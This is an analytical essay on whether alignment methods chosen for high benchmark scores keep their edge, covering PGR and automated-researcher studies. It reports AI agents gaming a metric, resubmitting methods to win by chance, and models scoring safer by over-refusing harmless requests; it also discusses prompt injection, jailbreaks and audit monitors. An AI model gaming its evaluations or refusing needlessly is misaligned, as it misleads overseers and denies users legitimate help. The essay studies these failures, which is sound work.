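If exact benchmarks predict preferences poorly because they give every question equal weight, better weights might help. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested this with 4,576 language models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, which together contain about 21,000 questions. They gave model $i$ a score $s_i$, the weighted sum of its results on each question, and chose the weights to minimise

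$$\sum_{i\text{ preferred to }j}\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

This is the same kind of loss that developers use to fit a reward model, except that it compares whole models and is used to learn how much weight each question should get. The weights were fitted on smaller models and tested on larger ones.

Reward models simulated the target preferences by scoring each language model's answers to the prompts of IFEval, a sixth benchmark left out of the weighting. The average scores determined the "true" ranking. The table gives rank correlations with that ranking for models with at least 70 billion parameters. The "best single task" is the one with the highest correlation among 52 tasks.

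| Goal and reward model | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, DPA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

With equal weights, the exact scores barely predicted these preferences. The learned weights did much better in three of the four rows, so the benchmarks did contain relevant information. In the other row, they did only slightly better than the best single task. The two helpfulness rows differ only in the reward model, yet their results are far apart, so it is hard to say how well the weights would predict what people themselves consider helpful.

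Errors in the target can also pass into the weights. If a reward model favours long answers, the fitting process will give more weight to questions that verbose models answer correctly. The new benchmark would then agree with the target partly because it shares the same bias, and testing it on unseen models wouldn't reveal this if the same reward model scored them.

The method also needs more data than comparisons of alignment methods can provide. Ordinary fitting took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Groups of as few as 20 models sometimes sufficed, but Gutierrez and colleagues found those groups by trying many and checking the results. They could not identify the groups in advance from the models' family or generation. A laboratory with ten alignment methods would have to use weights fitted to a large collection of existing models, then pay for human comparisons to find out whether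 those weights worked.

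## Do methods selected for a high exact score keep their advantage?

Picking the best of ten alignment methods is mild selection. Automated research systems now try hundreds of variants against one score and keep the best. The winner's lead should carry over to other tests if it comes from a better method, but not if the variant just happens to suit the questions, models and grader in that test. The fourth point of dispute is how much of the lead remains on a new test.

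Suppose ten methods vary in general quality with a standard deviation of 3 points, and in how well they suit the test with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring method will score about 4.9 points above the average, and 4.4 of those points will carry over to a different test. Now suppose a system tries 150 variants of one method, with standard deviations of only 1 point for general quality and 3 points for how well they suit the test. The highest-scoring variant will score about 8.4 points above the average, but only 0.8 of those points will carry over. This resembles overoptimising a reward model, except that the search is over methods instead of outputs.

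### Performance gap recovered

Much of the evidence comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels examples and a more capable model trains on those labels. The small model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured success as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

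$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If accuracy is 60% for the teacher, 75% for the student and 80% for the ceiling, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that falls to 58% scores −0.1. PGR is unreliable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. With a gap of 4 points, a one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.25.

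A program can compute PGR for any task with known answers. For chat preferences, the known answers are people's past choices between two replies. A high PGR means that the student predicts those choices well. Burns and colleagues did not use the student's predictions to train an assistant, so their results can't show whether people would have liked its answers.

### Three kinds of task in 2023

Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks with yes-or-no answers, on chess puzzles with a known best move, and on human choices between ChatGPT replies. Plain training on a teacher model's labels worked well on the language tasks and poorly on the human choices.

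| Task | PGR with plain training | Most useful addition | Effect of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | above 0.2, often above 0.5 for the largest students | confidence loss | from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to 0.4 or more when the models were closer in size | bootstrapping | clear gains, especially for larger students |
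| Chat preferences | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | extra training on the text of the conversations | 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

The confidence loss allows the student's predictions to differ from its teacher's. It replaces the teacher's label with a weighted average of that label and the student's own prediction rounded to "yes" or "no". For example, if the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student's prediction, which has a weight of 0.75, rounds to "yes", the new target is $0.25\times0.4+0.75\times1=0.85$. The version that Burns and colleagues used also requires a rough estimate of the share of answers that should be "yes", so it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

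In bootstrapping, the weak teacher labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for the next one. This helped on chess but produced only small gains on language tasks and none on chat preferences. Burns and colleagues found that plain training recovered less of the gap as the student grew on chess, but not on the other two kinds of task, which plausibly explains why smaller steps helped most on chess. A laboratory that had developed its method on chess would have chosen bootstrapping and gained nothing on preferences.

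EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiments with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of eight billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 informative datasets, so the basic effect carried over to other models. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average advantage was not statistically significant, and none of the other changes helped consistently. This is compatible with the 2023 result, since Burns and colleagues also found little benefit from the confidence loss when the two models were closer in size. However, someone working with small models could not rely on a gain measured with the largest ones.

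Selection can inflate PGR even within a single training run. Students often improved at first and then began to copy their teacher's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to choose when to stop training, PGR was about 15 percentage points higher on language tasks and about 5 points higher on chat preferences than at the end of training. They considered this cheating because nobody would have correct answers in the situation they wanted to imitate. They had checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

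The kind of error in the labels also matters. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate, some with random mistakes and others with mistakes on the longest questions, and students learned very different amounts from each set. In a simpler experiment, students trained on randomly flipped labels became far more accurate than the labels, but a student that could copy the teacher's errors exactly hardly improved. Random flips are therefore a poor substitute for human errors here too.

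### A search for the highest PGR

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran an automated search for methods with a high PGR. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The study came from a research programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat answers.

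Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and used the test-set scores to guide their search, so some of the improvement may be specific to that set. The agents also gamed the metric in ways the researchers had not foreseen.

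Wen and colleagues then tested two of the agents' ideas on datasets not used in the search, where the student had to judge whether a mathematical answer or a computer program was correct. The researchers could adjust each method's settings but not its components. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best idea from the chat task achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice the human-tuned baseline. The other idea achieved 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

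A third test used Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's production training system and its own data on chat helpfulness. Another of the top methods improved the held-out score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives it a PGR of 0.78 in the original search, so the method that reached 0.97 has not had this test.)

The way the method works helps explain the result. It corrects the teacher's labels by comparing them with the untrained student's preferences. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers answer B, while the student gives answer A a 90% chance of being better. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of

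$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7}=0.79$$

so the method overrules the teacher. If the student gives A only a 52% chance, the result is 0.32 and the teacher's label stands. On the production data, the base model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels usefully.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out those preferences badly, because they asked the model for a one-letter choice without letting it reason first. A better version might work. But they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents used to find them, so a method will transfer only if the new setting has the same features. The production test covered only one method and one way of asking the question, so it is weak evidence about automated research in general, but it is a clear reason not to adopt a method for its PGR alone.

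Withholding some questions does not always reveal this problem. On mathematics and code, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions chosen to differ from the training questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend searching for methods on several datasets at once, then testing those methods on new datasets.

### Several benchmarks for each goal

A second Anthropic study, published in August 2026, used a design much closer to that advice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page). The agents trained open models with about two to seven billion parameters, and each method had about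 half an hour on one processor.

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues computed the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed. They then combined $k$ benchmarks with a geometric mean:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},\qquad \text{total}=\Big(\prod_{b=1}^{k}c_b\Big)^{1/k}$$

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. A method that closes 50% of the gap on all three has a geometric mean of 50%. An agent therefore can't win by exploiting a single benchmark.

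| Design feature | Weak-to-strong study | Ten-behaviour study |
|---|---|---|
| Score that guides the search | PGR on one chat task | combined score on three to five benchmarks per behaviour |
| What agents submit | predictions | a trained model |
| Tests outside the search | two ideas on mathematics and code | a withheld benchmark for each behaviour, plus audits |
| Check for lost abilities | none reported | knowledge, mathematics and following instructions |
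| Test on a larger model | no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 | gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger |

The top method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues then applied whichever leading method had the best withheld score to a larger model, where the gains also held. They tested the same methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the responses. The methods did better than no training on almost every behaviour and conversation length. The Petri results are the cleaner test because nobody used them to select these methods.

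The two studies' tests on larger models differ in difficulty. One used a model 4.7 times the size of a small open model, which is still fairly small. The other moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and also changed the data and the training system. So the different outcomes can't be attributed to the use of several benchmarks alone.

Chen and colleagues tested that part of the design separately. When agents tackled prompt injection with only one benchmark to guide them, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On the two other benchmarks normally used in the search, the method widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. They repeated the test on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and all made progress on their own. On the measures they had not seen, the average change for each team's winning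 method was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main experiment, by contrast, agents that worked on two of these benchmarks together produced a method that also improved results on the third.

### Whether the top method is the best choice

Beating an untrained model on a withheld test is easier than keeping first place among 150 methods. A laboratory choosing a method needs to know whether it can do both. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the ranking by combined benchmark score and audited each method 100 times. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

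| Position by benchmark score | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmark score separated bad methods from decent ones but did little to separate decent methods from the best. On deception, the winner was no safer than a method from the middle of the ranking, with errors of about 0.6 on each score. On prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. With four methods per behaviour, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the benefit levels off or continues too slowly to detect. Either way, the last stage of the search raised the benchmark score much more clearly than it improved behaviour in the audits.

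They also ran searches that accepted only unusual ideas. On sycophancy, the winner of this search beat the original winner on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than no training. On power seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the unusual method was far safer in the audit. These are single runs, but the sycophancy result is a rank reversal between two measures of the same behaviour.

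Selection also inflates the winner's lead. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best method won on all seven behaviours the researchers had chosen. But each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the highest of so many noisy scores is biased upwards. Some agents also resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, which a monitor classed as cheating.

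### What the checks can miss

A search for a high score will exploit anything its checks don't cover. For example, a model can easily look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had agents improve ten behaviours at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 but refused too often, and the best attempt that passed the checks scored 21.6. Without a check on refusals, the search would have selected a less helpful assistant.

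The checks on general ability in the main experiment were looser. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 test questions, a method's score could drop by roughly 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but if the methods had no effect, we would expect some scores to rise, so training probably did reduce this ability. Someone who wants a helpful assistant would care about that loss, which the safety score does not measure.

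The withheld tests are also still proxies. The power-seeking test used new games from a collection the agents were already working on, and the privacy test was another part of an existing benchmark. The audits were more varied, but a Claude model both ran and judged them. Anthropic acknowledges that such audits only approximately measure harmful behaviour in real use, and that nobody has tested whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

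Success on a larger production model has the same limitation. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. This was much better than the earlier test on Sonnet 4, and it shows that agents can improve the audit score of a strong model. But Sonnet 5 searched on the production model itself and used Petri audits to guide the search, so the result doesn't show that a method chosen on one score will win on another.

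### Research without a reliable score

For some goals, no withheld benchmark can show whether a method keeps its advantage. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that alignment research contains many tasks with no clear criteria for success, on which people make systematic errors of judgment. One such task is deciding whether honesty tests on today's models provide any evidence about a much more capable model.

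They argue that researchers can't safely release a powerful system to find out whether it will cause a catastrophe, so they must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and simulated scenarios, and judge how far the results apply. Researchers could train an agent on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope it becomes good at designing better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn to predict the results of bad tests. Researchers couldn't directly measure how well the training transfers to the harder task without a reliable way to score that task.

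Combining many results adds another difficulty, because their errors may have a common cause. Suppose ten studies all find that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, they can all be wrong together 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI agents, which share training data and often the same underlying model.

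*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the problem to testing drugs. Experiments in a dish are safe but may not predict what happens in patients, while a trial in patients is informative but can kill them. Capabilities researchers can often get feedback that is fairly safe and fairly direct, such as a trading account's profit. The note questions whether alignment research has any equivalent.

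Others think much more of the work can be scored. The essay *Alignment is not solved*, which predates the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, points out that researchers can already measure weak-to-strong training with PGR and the behaviour of production models with automated audits. It suggests that in other areas they could write a scoring guide and revise it until it is hard to exploit. The essay also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite much of a year's work on them.

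Chen and colleagues respond more narrowly to Bowkis and colleagues. They chose behaviours with public benchmarks so that a fallible person would not have to judge whether each fix worked, but people still chose the benchmarks and decided what counted as a good test. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Another version of their report has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

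Anthropic's more ambitious reply is that progress on problems with a score helps to supervise work on problems without one. Suppose agents find a weak-to-strong method that works across many fields. Researchers could then use their own unreliable judgements of, say, research plans as the weak labels and train a stronger model on them. If the method worked, the model would judge plans better than the people who labelled them, and its judgements could guide further automated research.

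This plan requires the method to work on a task for which nobody could compute PGR, and that kind of transfer is in dispute. In the April study, one idea that did well on chat and mathematics failed on code, and the researchers found out only because they knew which programs were correct. EleutherAI made a similar point about its own uneven results. Someone has to verify that a model has learned the intended task, and that requires a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision.

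Learning from easier examples does not guarantee success on harder ones either. When Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on puzzles overall but not on the hardest ones.

Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could test part of the plan now. Researchers could choose tasks that experts judge well and other people judge badly, train on the non-experts' labels, and grade the results against the experts' answers. If a method won on mathematics and on several such tasks, that would be stronger evidence that it works where no expert exists. A laboratory that wants a more helpful chat assistant can check more easily, by paying people to compare the finished models.
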